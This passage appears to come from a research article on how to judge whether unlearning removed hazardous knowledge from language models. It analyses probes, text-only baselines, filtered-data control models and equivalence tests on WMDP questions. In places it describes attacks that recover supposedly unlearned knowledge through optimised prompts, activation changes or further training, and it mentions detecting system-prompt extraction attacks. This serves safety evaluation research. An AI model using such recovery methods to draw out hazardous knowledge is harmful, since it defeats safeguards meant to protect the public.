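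The models' own answers are in some ways more informative than the probe. After RMU, Zephyr scored 31.2% on all 1,273 biology questions, about five standard errors above 25%. Either the model still knew some of the answers or it could infer them from the wording of the options. For cybersecurity, 25% may be the wrong target. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled questions did not test dangerous knowledge, and estimates that a model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would score about 30%.

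The number of training questions matters as much as the number of test questions. For a simple case, take questions with two possible answers and a model that represents the correct one as a vector of length m pointing in one direction or its opposite. Add independent noise with a variance of one to each of the d entries. A basic linear probe estimates the direction by averaging over n labelled examples, and its accuracy on new questions is approximately

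Φ(m² / √(m² + d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With unlimited examples, the accuracy would be Φ(m).

Zephyr's activation vectors have 4,096 entries. With m = 1, an ideal linear probe would be right 84% of the time, but one trained on 636 examples would be right only 64% of the time. With m = 0.5, the ideal probe would score 69% and the trained one 54%, which is near the upper limit of what guessing would be likely to score on 636 test questions. The loss would be negligible with the 950,028 labels in Voita and Titov's grammar experiments. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and careful training can exploit that, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much a small training set can lower a probe's accuracy.

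### Random labels when each question appears once

As with the fixed random answers in *Cosine Misleads*, assigning a random letter to each WMDP question gives an expected control accuracy of 25%, because no question occurs in both the training and test halves. Selectivity is therefore the probe's accuracy on the real answers minus 25 points.

In a single experiment, selectivity is less precise than that, because the control score also has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the two scores' errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Researchers could reduce the extra error by averaging the control score over many sets of random labels, but the average would only get closer to 25%, a value they already knew before the experiment.

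Since every probe has the same expected control score, the most selective probe is the one with the highest accuracy on held-out questions. Pimentel and colleagues recommended choosing probes by accuracy alone for different reasons, and Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to avoid doing so.

Researchers could repair the control task by assigning random labels to something that does recur, such as a question's topic. Li and colleagues sorted the 1,520 biology questions of an earlier version of WMDP into six topics, including 345 questions on viral vectors and 240 on dual-use virology. Researchers could draw a random letter for each topic and label every question on that topic with it, in both training and testing. A probe could then learn the control task by recognising topics, as Hewitt and Liang's probes did by recognising words.

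Such a control would show whether a probe can still tell topics apart after unlearning. If it cannot, the knowledge probe's failure is unsurprising and is only weak evidence about whether the weights still contain the hazardous knowledge.

Selectivity with topic labels as the control would, however, be a misleading measure of knowledge. Suppose that a probe on the original model gets 64% of the real answers and 100% of the topic labels right, for a selectivity of −36 points. After RMU has pushed the topics towards the same vector, the scores might be 27% and 40%, for a selectivity of −13 points. Selectivity would have risen because the control became harder, even though the probe found less of the knowledge.

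The topic control also allows a shortcut that may not work in the real task. If the position of the correct option is random, information that a question is about viral vectors does not help a probe choose between A and D. The control would be more relevant if the labels were answers rather than letters, because some answers are common within a topic. With only six topics, researchers would also have to average over many draws, since a single draw could easily give several topics the same letter.

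Another option is to write several versions of each question and give them all the same random letter. If versions of one question appear in both the training and test halves, the probe can score better by memorising its letter. But it can then memorise the real answers too, so the researchers would have created the shortcut they wanted to measure.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), an older study of factual knowledge, used a random model as a baseline instead of random labels. It searched for prompts that would make BERT complete factual statements, then repeated the search on a copy with random weights to see how much the prompts could learn from the training examples alone. With one search method, accuracy on the random model was 0%. But for six types of fact, the same method found prompts that made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The random model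 was harder to steer, so it understated how well the prompts could exploit the examples. Researchers using 0% as the baseline would have attributed too much of the trained model's score to knowledge.

### The trade-off between the two errors

Researchers who want a selective probe can still restrict it in advance, for example by using a low-rank linear probe. This lowers false positives but raises false negatives.

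An invented example shows how this affects a claim that knowledge is absent. Two probes are each tested on 636 questions, and the researchers report knowledge if accuracy exceeds 28.4%, the upper end of the range for guessing. The flexible probe averages 27% even if the model has no relevant knowledge, because it picks up some patterns in the wording. The selective probe does not pick up those patterns, but it also detects less of the model's knowledge.

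| | Selective probe | Flexible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy if the knowledge is absent | 25% | 27% |
| Average accuracy if the knowledge is present | 27.5% | 31% |
| False positives | 2.5% | 22% |
| False negatives | 69% | 8% |
| Factor by which a success raises the odds of presence | about 12 | about 4 |
| Factor by which a failure raises the odds of absence | about 1.4 | about 10 |

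The selective probe is clearly better for showing that a model has the knowledge, but the flexible probe is better for supporting a claim of absence. If absence and presence seemed equally likely beforehand, the selective probe's failure raises the probability of absence to only 59%, while the flexible probe's failure raises it to about 91%.

The trade-off is not inevitable, since Hewitt and Liang's smallest MLP probe lost almost no accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. With only 636 training questions, a restricted probe might even find more of the knowledge than a flexible one, which would fit noise. But researchers can establish this only by testing the probes on models they know have the knowledge, ideally in the form that unlearning leaves it in.

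### What codelength adds

Description length makes better use of a small set of questions than a single split into halves. If the first block of the online code contains 127 of the 1,273 biology questions, the probe has to predict the other 1,146. (Researchers can get a similar benefit for accuracy by rotating which questions they hold out.)

The difficulty is that a probe can save only a few bits. The uniform code for all 1,273 answers takes 2,546 bits. A probe that matched the original Zephyr's accuracy of 63.7% and was equally confident about every question would save about 610 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to encode the probe itself. At 31.2%, Zephyr's accuracy after RMU, the saving would be about 18 bits, or 0.7% of the total, which is probably less than the number of bits needed to encode the probe.

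The saving would be larger if the probe could identify which answers the model had retained. We would expect an accuracy of 31.2% from a model that retained about 105 answers and picked the rest at random. A probe that identified exactly those 105 could save 210 bits, but training it to do so would again use up some or all of the saving.

Codelength could therefore show that an unlearned model has retained most of its knowledge in a form the probe can decode, but it is unlikely to show that a small amount remains. It also does not prevent the false negatives that affected RMU and Liu and colleagues' method, because the probe receives the same disturbed activations or output scores, and answers it cannot decode from them do not shorten the code.

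## Baselines that see only the text

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options correctly answers 46% of WMDP's biology questions, well above the 25% expected by chance. This is presumably because the question writers made the correct option more precise than the others. If a probe scored 46% by picking up option length, a researcher who took 25% as the baseline would conclude, after correcting for guessing, that the model's activations contain the answers to 28% of the questions.

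The length rule also affects what low scores mean. After RMU, Zephyr scored 31.2%, and the linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on unlearned models scored only slightly above 25%. Both scores are lower than the length rule's, so the probes missed even a cue that was visible in the prompt. A model that lacked the knowledge could still use such cues, and models trained without the relevant text did score about 40%. A score close to 25% therefore suggests that unlearning disrupted how the model handles these questions, whether or not it removed the hazardous facts.

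### Answering without the question

O'Brien and colleagues also showed three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the release of WMDP, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions.

Guessing from the options alone can involve reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* counts a question as flawed only if models answer it from the options alone but guess the question wrongly. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice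 Test-Takers* (2025) examined the reasoning that models write before answering, and found that models recall facts and eliminate options even when they cannot see the question.

On WMDP the two explanations are hard to separate. One question that all three models guessed is about an enzyme's role in influenza A replication. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only true description of how influenza replicates, so a model could choose it for either reason.

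Invented facts avoid this ambiguity. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that Gemma 2 9B answered more than 63% of TOFU's multiple-choice questions correctly before it had seen any text about the fictional authors. In one question, about how a novelist uses her Chilean background, all five wrong options contain words such as "mistakenly" or "inaccurately" that mark them as wrong.

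### Two repaired sets of biology questions

O'Brien and colleagues built two subsets of the 1,273 biology questions to reduce these shortcuts. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. Random guessing would have removed only about 20. Their own model, trained on unfiltered data, scored 73.33% on the removed questions and 43.20% on the rest.

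The 868 questions are still partly guessable, because a question stayed in if just one of the three models missed it. Subtracting the 405 removed questions from each model's correct answers shows that Llama 3.3 could still answer 33.5% of the remaining ones correctly from the options alone, Llama 4 Scout 28.7% and OLMo 26.8%. A fourth model that wasn't used to select the questions might do better. The models trained on filtered data scored about 34% on this subset, so comparing them with 25% would probably overstate what they know. The selection may also have removed questions that the three models answered from real knowledge of biology.

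In the second subset, the model receives the question without the list of options, and the researchers compute the probability it gives to the text of each option as the answer. They correct for length, since each additional token lowers a text's probability, and take the option with the highest corrected probability. This method doesn't work for questions with options that refer to other options, such as "all of the above", so they removed 197 questions and kept 1,076.

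A model that never sees the options together cannot pick the longest or the odd one out, but it may still favour an option because its wording is common, whether or not it is true. The format is also harder, because a model that would recognise the right answer in a list may not give that exact phrasing a high probability. The second subset therefore reduces false positives but risks more false negatives.

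### A floor for the cybersecurity questions

A different problem with WMDP's cybersecurity questions is that some test harmless knowledge. Human raters for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* found 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128, including one about which command changes a file's permissions and another about which of four programs compresses files.

An ideal unlearning method would leave the answers to these 20 questions intact. Before unlearning, Gemma 2 9B scored 58% on the whole test. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

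(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

The harmless questions tend to be basic, so 58% is probably too low for them. If the model got all 20 right, it would score 37%, the same as the paper's own unlearning method.

Because the sample is small, the share of harmless questions in the full test could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, even if the raters' judgements are right. That puts the ideal score between about 28% and 42%, depending on how well the model does on those questions. The calculation also assumes that the model can only guess at random on the dangerous questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack had raised accuracy,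 but in only 14% of the other seven. This could be chance, but some apparent recoveries of knowledge may be recoveries of the ability to guess.

### Probes compared with text classifiers

Baselines that see only the text can score well above chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of difficulty, from recalling a fact to creating something new. Chance accuracy is 16.7%, but a classifier using only word frequencies scored 73%. A probe that also scored 73% would be far above chance but no more accurate than this baseline.

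Several studies from 2026 report both scores. Tsatsos compared probes for harmful requests with the best of several text classifiers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probed, among other things, whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict whether a request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether carrying it out changes anything in the world. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write the conclusion of a logical argument and tried to predict whether that conclusion was correct. Their baseline used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

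| Study and label | Measure | Text only | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos, harmful requests, XSTest | AUROC | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
| Tsatsos, harmful requests, second set | AUROC | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, events after training | Accuracy | 94.0–95.2% | 98.2% |
| Choo and colleagues, ordinary requests | All three labels right | 83.3–86.0% | 92.5–94.8% |
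| Choo and colleagues, misleading requests | All three labels right | 35.9–38.6% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Villuri and colleagues, correct answers, strict grading | AUROC | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Villuri and colleagues, correct answers, lenient grading | AUROC | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Villuri and colleagues' text-only baseline beat the probes by 12 to 13 points, and adding the activations to it did not help. The baseline did well because the four-billion-parameter model mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which made its wrong answers easy to recognize from the text. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment cannot show whether the activations contain information that the text does not.

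Choo and colleagues used misleading requests to test whether a probe follows the meaning of a request even when its wording points the other way. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On such requests, the probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 points to 20–24. But the probes' accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so wording had probably contributed to their success on ordinary requests.

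The probes' advantage also depends on the label. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the year mentioned in a question was almost enough to tell whether it concerned events after training. Activations added at most about three points to the best baseline for predicting whether the model would answer correctly, which was within the noise. They added 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, which is the model's own choice. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for the types of step in a model's written reasoning and found that activations beat text overall, but not for the step of breaking a problem into parts, which models tend to mark with stock phrases.

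### Why shuffled labels miss these shortcuts

A test with shuffled labels would catch none of these shortcuts. Suppose a probe on WMDP relies entirely on option length and scores 46%. Once the researchers shuffle the answers, the longest option is no longer right more often than the others, and the probe falls to 25%. A probe that had found real knowledge would also fall to 25%, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both length and knowledge. The length probe therefore has a selectivity of 21 points, even though the model may have none of the knowledge being tested.

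*The Model's Tell* (2026), which uses probes to detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, explains that shuffling removes any structure aligned with the labels and leaves only noise to fit. It takes the resulting drop in accuracy to chance as confirmation that the probes respond to features of the attacks relevant to leakage. But the wording of the attacks is also aligned with the labels, so the accuracy of a probe that recognised only stock phrases would have dropped to chance too. Barez and colleagues similarly go beyond the evidence when they read high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

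*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates models of brain recordings. In one of its tests, accuracy fell from 0.793 to an average of 0.502 over 100 permutations of the labels, and the paper concludes only that the result depends on the labels. Yu and colleagues also shuffle labels to test for that dependence, and they use a separate text classifier to test for cues in the wording.

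The choice of baseline can considerably change how well a probe appears to perform. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) studies how a model represents the personas it is given for academic writing. Its probe for a persona's role was 94.0% accurate, which is 36.5 points better than with shuffled labels but only 26.4 points better than a text classifier.

Random labels could expose the length shortcut on WMDP if researchers picked the "correct" option for each question at random but made the longest option correct 46% of the time. A probe that relied on length would then do as well on the control as on the real answers. This works only for shortcuts that the researchers have already thought of.

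### Excess Separability

In August 2026, Braun introduced a method that combines random labels with the strongest available text classifier to detect whether a model has trained on a set of test questions. The method needs this suspect set and a reference set that the model has not seen. At each layer, a linear probe learns to tell the two sets apart. If the probe does this better than a classifier that never uses the audited model's computation, the model may be recognising questions it has seen.

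The text classifier uses character sequences, counts such as length and punctuation, the average of the token vectors before the first layer, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. Excess separability at a layer is the probe's accuracy at that layer minus the text classifier's accuracy.

Braun first showed that this difference is unreliable by itself. In simulations without any exposure, the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 99% as the text classifier's features increased from 96 to 1,200. With more features it overfitted and did worse on held-out items, which made the probe look better by comparison. The final method therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth:

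T = Σ w_ℓ (accuracy at layer ℓ − placebo accuracy at layer ℓ).

The weights w_ℓ sum to zero, so subtracting the same text score at every layer would make no difference. The placebo is a probe that separates two groups of reference items with different wording. The model was trained on neither group, so the placebo estimates the effect of wording alone at each layer. Randomly permuting the labels of the suspect and reference items shows how large T can get by chance. The text classifier is no longer part of T, but it is still used to determine whether the test is admissible.

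On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts from before and after a cutoff date, the text classifier was right 85.5% of the time. The probes had also found a difference between the two sets, but Braun declined to give a verdict because the sets differ so much in topic and vocabulary. In four comparisons between training and held-out text from the Pile, a public training dataset, the text classifier performed at chance and the test found no difference.

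The most informative experiment used models whose developers had inserted a random half of a benchmark into the training data, either 7 or 50 times. Random selection makes the two halves alike, and the text classifier scored only 51%. One of four tests gave a significant result (p = 0.0075), but it was for 7 repetitions, even though 50 should have left a stronger trace. Braun then repeated the placebo with different random splits and found that its estimate varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the permutation results did. Including this variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun gave no verdict.

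The tests at 50 repetitions found nothing either, although Braun describes that model as having demonstrably memorised the items. We can identify this as a false negative about exposure because the model's training history is known. Without that history, an auditor might have taken the result as a sign that the model had never seen the questions.

### Reasoning and harmless knowledge inside the model

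A text classifier trained on a few hundred questions learns only from those questions. A language model also has general knowledge, which can help it answer a question about hazardous biology without any hazardous knowledge. For example, it can rule out options that contradict a textbook or don't make sense.

In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues gave a small model logical premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It answered yes all 1,200 times, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Two text baselines scored 0.76 and 0.64. When the same model was probed on the conclusion alone, the probe still reached 0.82, because the model's activations contained information about which conclusions were plausible that the text baselines missed. For conclusions made false by swapping who did what to whom, the probe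 scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them, so in those cases it did depend on the argument.

Researchers could run this kind of baseline on WMDP by probing a model's activations on the answer options without the question. This would control for guessing from the options, but not for ordinary virology knowledge that helps only once the model has read the question.

Using a more capable language model as the text baseline creates the opposite problem. Llama 3.3 may have scored 54.67% from the answer options partly because it has some of the hazardous knowledge, and subtracting its score would then hide the same knowledge in the audited model. The baseline needs the audited model's general knowledge without the hazardous knowledge, and no classifier trained on the test questions can meet that requirement.

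## Language models that never saw the data

Researchers can train a second language model as a baseline that has the audited model's general knowledge but not its hazardous knowledge. They use the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens, but remove the hazardous material from the training data. This second model is the never-exposed model, and its counterpart trained on the complete data is the exposed model.

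The researchers then apply one probe procedure to both models, with the same questions, the same split into training and test halves, the same layers and tokens, and the same way of tuning the probe. Each model needs its own probe, because two separately trained models usually arrange their activations differently. (*RULER* (2026), which compares activation vectors directly, avoids this problem by pairing the models' random seeds, so that the vectors stay nearly identical.)

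A probe on a never-exposed model can still learn from its labelled questions, favour long options, and use the model's knowledge of ordinary biology or of which options are plausible. These also help a probe on the exposed model, so subtracting the never-exposed model's probe accuracy from the exposed model's removes their contribution. Using an untrained network as the baseline removes less. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses both baselines for image classifiers that should have forgotten one class of image. The untrained network shows how much of the class a test can recover from simple visual features such as texture, and the network retrained without that class shows how much a test can recover once a network has learned the other classes.

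### How O'Brien and colleagues built their models

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of such models for the biology questions in WMDP. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. Half of the last 50 billion were also web pages, and the rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia, instruction data and similar sources. This final phase contained more science than usual, because the unfiltered model had to do well on WMDP for the effect of filtering to be measurable. They trained only long enough for that model to pass 50% on the biology questions.

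The filter uses a blocklist of technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 15,231 papers on the topics that WMDP covers. After pruning, the list had 6,178 terms, including "polyomavirus" and "viral evolution". The strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter works the same way in the main phase. In the final phase, a classifier checks the documents that the blocklist flagged and restores about half of them, so the weak filter removes only 4.96%.

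All models had to train on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones went through their data slightly more than once. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text similar.

### Scores of the filtered and unfiltered models

The table gives the accuracy of the models' own answers, not of probes. Chance is 25% in the three WMDP columns, which cover the full biology test and its two repaired subsets.

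| Filter in the main phase, final phase | All 1,273 questions (%) | 868 less guessable questions (%) | 1,076 questions, options scored singly (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist, blocklist (strong filter) | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist, blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blocklist and classifier in both phases | – | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
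| Blocklist and classifier, blocklist | – | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

(The paper gives slightly different figures for some of these models in different places.)

On the full test, the unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance and the strongly filtered model scored 14.9 points above, so more than half of the unfiltered model's lead did not depend on the text the filter removed. The pattern is similar on the less guessable questions, where all four filtered models scored at least six standard errors above 25%.

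When the researchers scored each option separately, all four filtered models fell to chance. Their scores ranged from 24.4% to 26.8%, within the range of about 22.4% to 27.6% expected from guessing on 1,076 questions. The most likely explanation for the difference between formats is that the filtered models were good at choosing among visible options but had learned few of the facts. But even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% in this harder format, so a filtered model could have learned some of the answers and still score near chance.

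### Was it ignorance or lack of practice?

A filter that removes biology text could also remove biology exams, and with them some practice in answering multiple-choice questions. To test whether this explained the filtered model's lower score, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, screened with the blocklist. On the less guessable questions, the unfiltered model improved from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. Both models had already seen millions of instruction examples, which probably explains why more practice helped so little. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filtered model most likely scored lower because it lacked the knowledge.

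Further training also helps distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, changes a model's activations on hazardous text. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions. But after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, they quickly regained their scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted training on hazardous text itself far better than the other models, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The circuit-broken models therefore did not have the least hazardous knowledge, even though they scored lowest at first.

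The filtered models could still reason about biology. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, they did well when the prompt included the abstract of the paper containing the answer. This supports using them as a baseline, because they could use this kind of information when they had it.

One experiment with filtered models showed how a test can raise scores without finding knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to the activations that would make a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied it to the rest. The change worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even in filtered models, but not when each option was scored separately. They suspect that it triggered general guessing strategies.

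Feng and colleagues produced a similar effect with a prompt. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to search for a prompt that worked well on this copy. Placing that prompt before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Running the same attack on a model that never saw the data would show how large a rise to expect when there is no knowledge to recover.

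O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' answers and their resistance to attacks, but did not report probe accuracies. They leave the question of what ignorance looks like inside a network to future research, and released the models partly to support that work. Their results therefore show how the models' answers differ, but not how much lower a probe's accuracy would be on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one.

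### Retrained models as null controls

Unlearning researchers have long treated a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal result. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluations should compare an unlearned model's activations with those of a retrained model, because a model can pass tests of its outputs while its activations still contain recoverable traces of the data. A retrained model can also serve as a null control, since it has no such traces and anything a test detects in it is a false positive.

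Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested whether someone who reads only a model's responses can tell which questions it was supposed to forget. They scored responses for refusals and repetitive text, then compared the scores on questions about the forgotten TOFU authors with those on similar questions about newly invented authors. The retrained model had seen neither group, so its AUROC should be 0.5, and the 95% interval included 0.5 at all three model sizes. For eleven unlearned models, the AUROC differed from 0.5 by 0.10 to 0.37.

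Some null controls give less clear results. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests whether groups of examples were part of a model's training data. On a model retrained without the removed groups, two versions of the test correctly classified those groups as outside the training data 87% and 94% of the time, and wrongly classified the rest as training data. Without the retrained model, a researcher might have blamed the unlearning method for these errors.

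A single retrained model cannot show how much the result depends on randomness in training. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, trained five. Their models recognise the same person in photographs from different cameras, and the attacks try to tell whose photographs a model was trained on. When they compared each retrained model with the other four, the attacks had an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of about 0.5. They then used the spread among the five to judge a model trained by their own method.

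In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured the same kind of noise in language models. They continued training nine small models on invented facts, some of which the models would later have to forget. They trained the never-exposed reference on the same data in the same order, but left out the facts to be forgotten. When they repeated the reference training, one fact in ten shifted by at least 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In some model families the shifts were much larger. Two models can therefore differ noticeably on a fact that neither has seen.

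### The exposure effect

The exposure effect is the accuracy of a probe on an exposed or audited model minus the accuracy of the same probe procedure on the never-exposed model:

exposure effect = A(audited) − A(never-exposed).

In an invented example, a developer has tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and researchers test a probe on 1,000 held-out questions with four options each. The probe gets 36% right. With shuffled labels it scores 25%, and a classifier given only the text scores 34%. The same probe procedure scores 35% on a model that was never trained on the hazardous data and 55% on one that was.

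| Baseline | Result for the audited model | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, 25% | Selectivity of 11 points | The model has kept some of the knowledge |
| Codelength | About 43 of 2,000 bits saved, before the cost of the probe | Too little to judge |
| Text only, 34% | 2 points above the baseline | Wording explains most of the score |
| Never-exposed model, 35% | Exposure effect of 1 point | Little sign of the knowledge |

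(The codelength row assumes that the probe is equally confident about every question.)

Selectivity is misleading here because a model that never saw the hazardous text would still have a selectivity of 10 points. Codelength has the same problem, since the probe would save about 36 bits on the never-exposed model. A control function would not help either, because in theory its gain is the same for every model that preserves the question. The text-only classifier gets close to the right answer, but it cannot account for ordinary biological knowledge.

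Exposure to the hazardous text raised the exposed model's accuracy by 20 points, from 35% to 55%. The audited model has 1 point of that gain, or 5%.

The sampling error is much larger than this. If the errors on the two models are independent, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,000) = 0.021,

or 2.1 points. The 95% margin is about 4.2 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from −3.2 to 5.2. The upper end is about a quarter of the 20-point gap. The experiment is therefore compatible with complete removal and also with a model that has kept a quarter of what the probe can detect.

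The margin depends on how often exactly one of the two probes is right, so it would be smaller if they tended to be right on the same questions. If exactly one were right on 20% of the questions, the margin would be about 2.8 points, and researchers could rule out anything above 3.8 points. They should therefore publish the results for each question as well as the two averages.

A score of 27%, well below the never-exposed model's 35%, would have suggested that unlearning had disrupted more than the hazardous knowledge, as Zephyr's score after RMU did. It would not have been better evidence of removal. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with two unlearning methods, which pushed the AUC of one attack down to 0.28 and 0.33, well below the retrained models' 0.5. The models still recognised the deleted people almost as well as before.

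The same calculation can be done with the real scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models. The strongly filtered model can serve as the never-exposed baseline for the weakly filtered one, since a filtered model cannot be its own baseline. When each answer option was scored separately, the weakly filtered model scored 2.3 points higher than the strongly filtered one, and the gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models was 11.9 points. The margin of error on the 2.3-point difference is about 3.7 points, so the true difference could be as high as 6 points, or half the gap. On the less guessable questions, the weakly filtered model scored 1.4 points lower than the strongly filtered one, but the upper limit on the difference is still about two fifths of the gap. Tests of this size can show that filtering made a difference, but they cannot show that the weak filter was as thorough as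 the strong one.

### Equivalence margins and positive controls

Ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to claims of absence because their starting assumption is that there is no effect, and a small or noisy experiment will usually fail to reject it. In an extreme example from Yang and Yeung, the test ranks the facts a model should have forgotten among comparison facts that it never learned. With four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70. Because they tested up to 20 unlearned models at once, they needed a p-value of about 1 in 400. The test therefore could not have rejected any model, however much a model had retained, and all 820 passed. With 16 comparison facts instead of four, 498 of the models failed.

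In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest effect they would regard as negligible, and conclude that the knowledge is absent only if the data rule out anything larger. In the invented example, the data would support this conclusion with a margin of 6 points, but not with a margin of 2 points, a tenth of the gap. Even if the observed exposure effect were exactly zero, a 2-point margin would require about 4,400 questions, more than WMDP has across all its subjects. If the probes disagreed on only 20% of the questions, about 1,900 would be enough.

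Yang and Yeung used 0.93 nats, the noise from retraining, as their margin. Of the 322 models that passed their improved test, only 28% were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. For the others, the test had only failed to find a difference. But a margin based on noise is widest where training is least reproducible. When Yang and Yeung set their final thresholds this way, most of the models that qualified came from the family with the noisiest retraining. For hazardous knowledge, the margin should depend on how much harm the remaining knowledge could do, which is difficult to translate into points of accuracy because a few retained answers could matter more than a hundred others.

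Equivalence is meaningful only if the test can detect the knowledge when it is there, and the exposed model is the positive control for that. If the probe had scored 36% on the exposed model too, we could conclude nothing about the audited model from the exposure effect of 1 point. This can happen in practice. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares a model with one retrained without the deleted data and shows little separation between the two. An evaluator who relied on such measurements could fail to detect even a perfect deletion.

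The positive control also provides an estimate of how much of a model's knowledge the probe can read, which was unknown in the earlier analysis of WMDP probes. If the exposed model answers 60% of the questions correctly and the never-exposed model answers 35%, the models differ by 25 points, and the probe's 20-point gap is four fifths of that difference.

However, the exposed model stores its knowledge in the ordinary way, so it shows only that the probe would detect the same knowledge in a filtered model if filtering had failed to keep some of it out. For audits of unlearning, a better positive control would be an unlearned model from which researchers have already recovered the knowledge, such as Łucki and colleagues' RMU model.

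Yang and Yeung ran a similar test on 45 combinations of model and random seed. In all 45, it rejected the model that had learned the facts, and in 44 it accepted the reference model that had never seen them. But when Yang and Yeung lowered the scores of the correct answers in a model that still knew them, the altered model passed every test in 12 of the 45 cases.

Control models can also be exposed to small amounts of the data. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained models on some of the people who should have been excluded. When 2% of these people were included, neither the average over all the people nor the attacks detected it; both needed 5%. But when they ranked all 676 people individually at 2%, the 14 who had been included were all in the top 15. An average can therefore miss a small remainder that shows up in the results for individual items. A similar series of models exposed to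 2%, 5% and 10% of the hazardous text would show how much knowledge a probe is likely to miss.

The test questions should also be worded differently from anything the unlearning method used. Yang and Yeung compared unlearned models with a reference model that had never been exposed to the facts. The unlearned models that matched the reference well on familiar phrasings still assigned the facts a higher probability than the reference did in new phrasings, by 2.82 nats on average, or a factor of about 17.

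### Errors in the filter and the replacement text

If hazardous text gets through the filter, the never-exposed model will learn some of the knowledge and score too high. The exposure effect will then look too small, making it too easy to claim that the knowledge is absent.

On held-out papers and rewritten versions of them, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98.0% of the relevant documents. Adding 1,027 relevant web pages raised the figure to 98.2%, so the blocklist caught all of those pages. But the researchers had chosen them from documents that the blocklist had already caught, so the test doesn't show how well it catches relevant web pages with fewer than two of the listed terms, such as those that describe the same facts in everyday language. The 2% of documents that the blocklist missed may also contain more than 2% of the knowledge, since one surviving document can be enough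 for a model to learn a fact that many others repeat.

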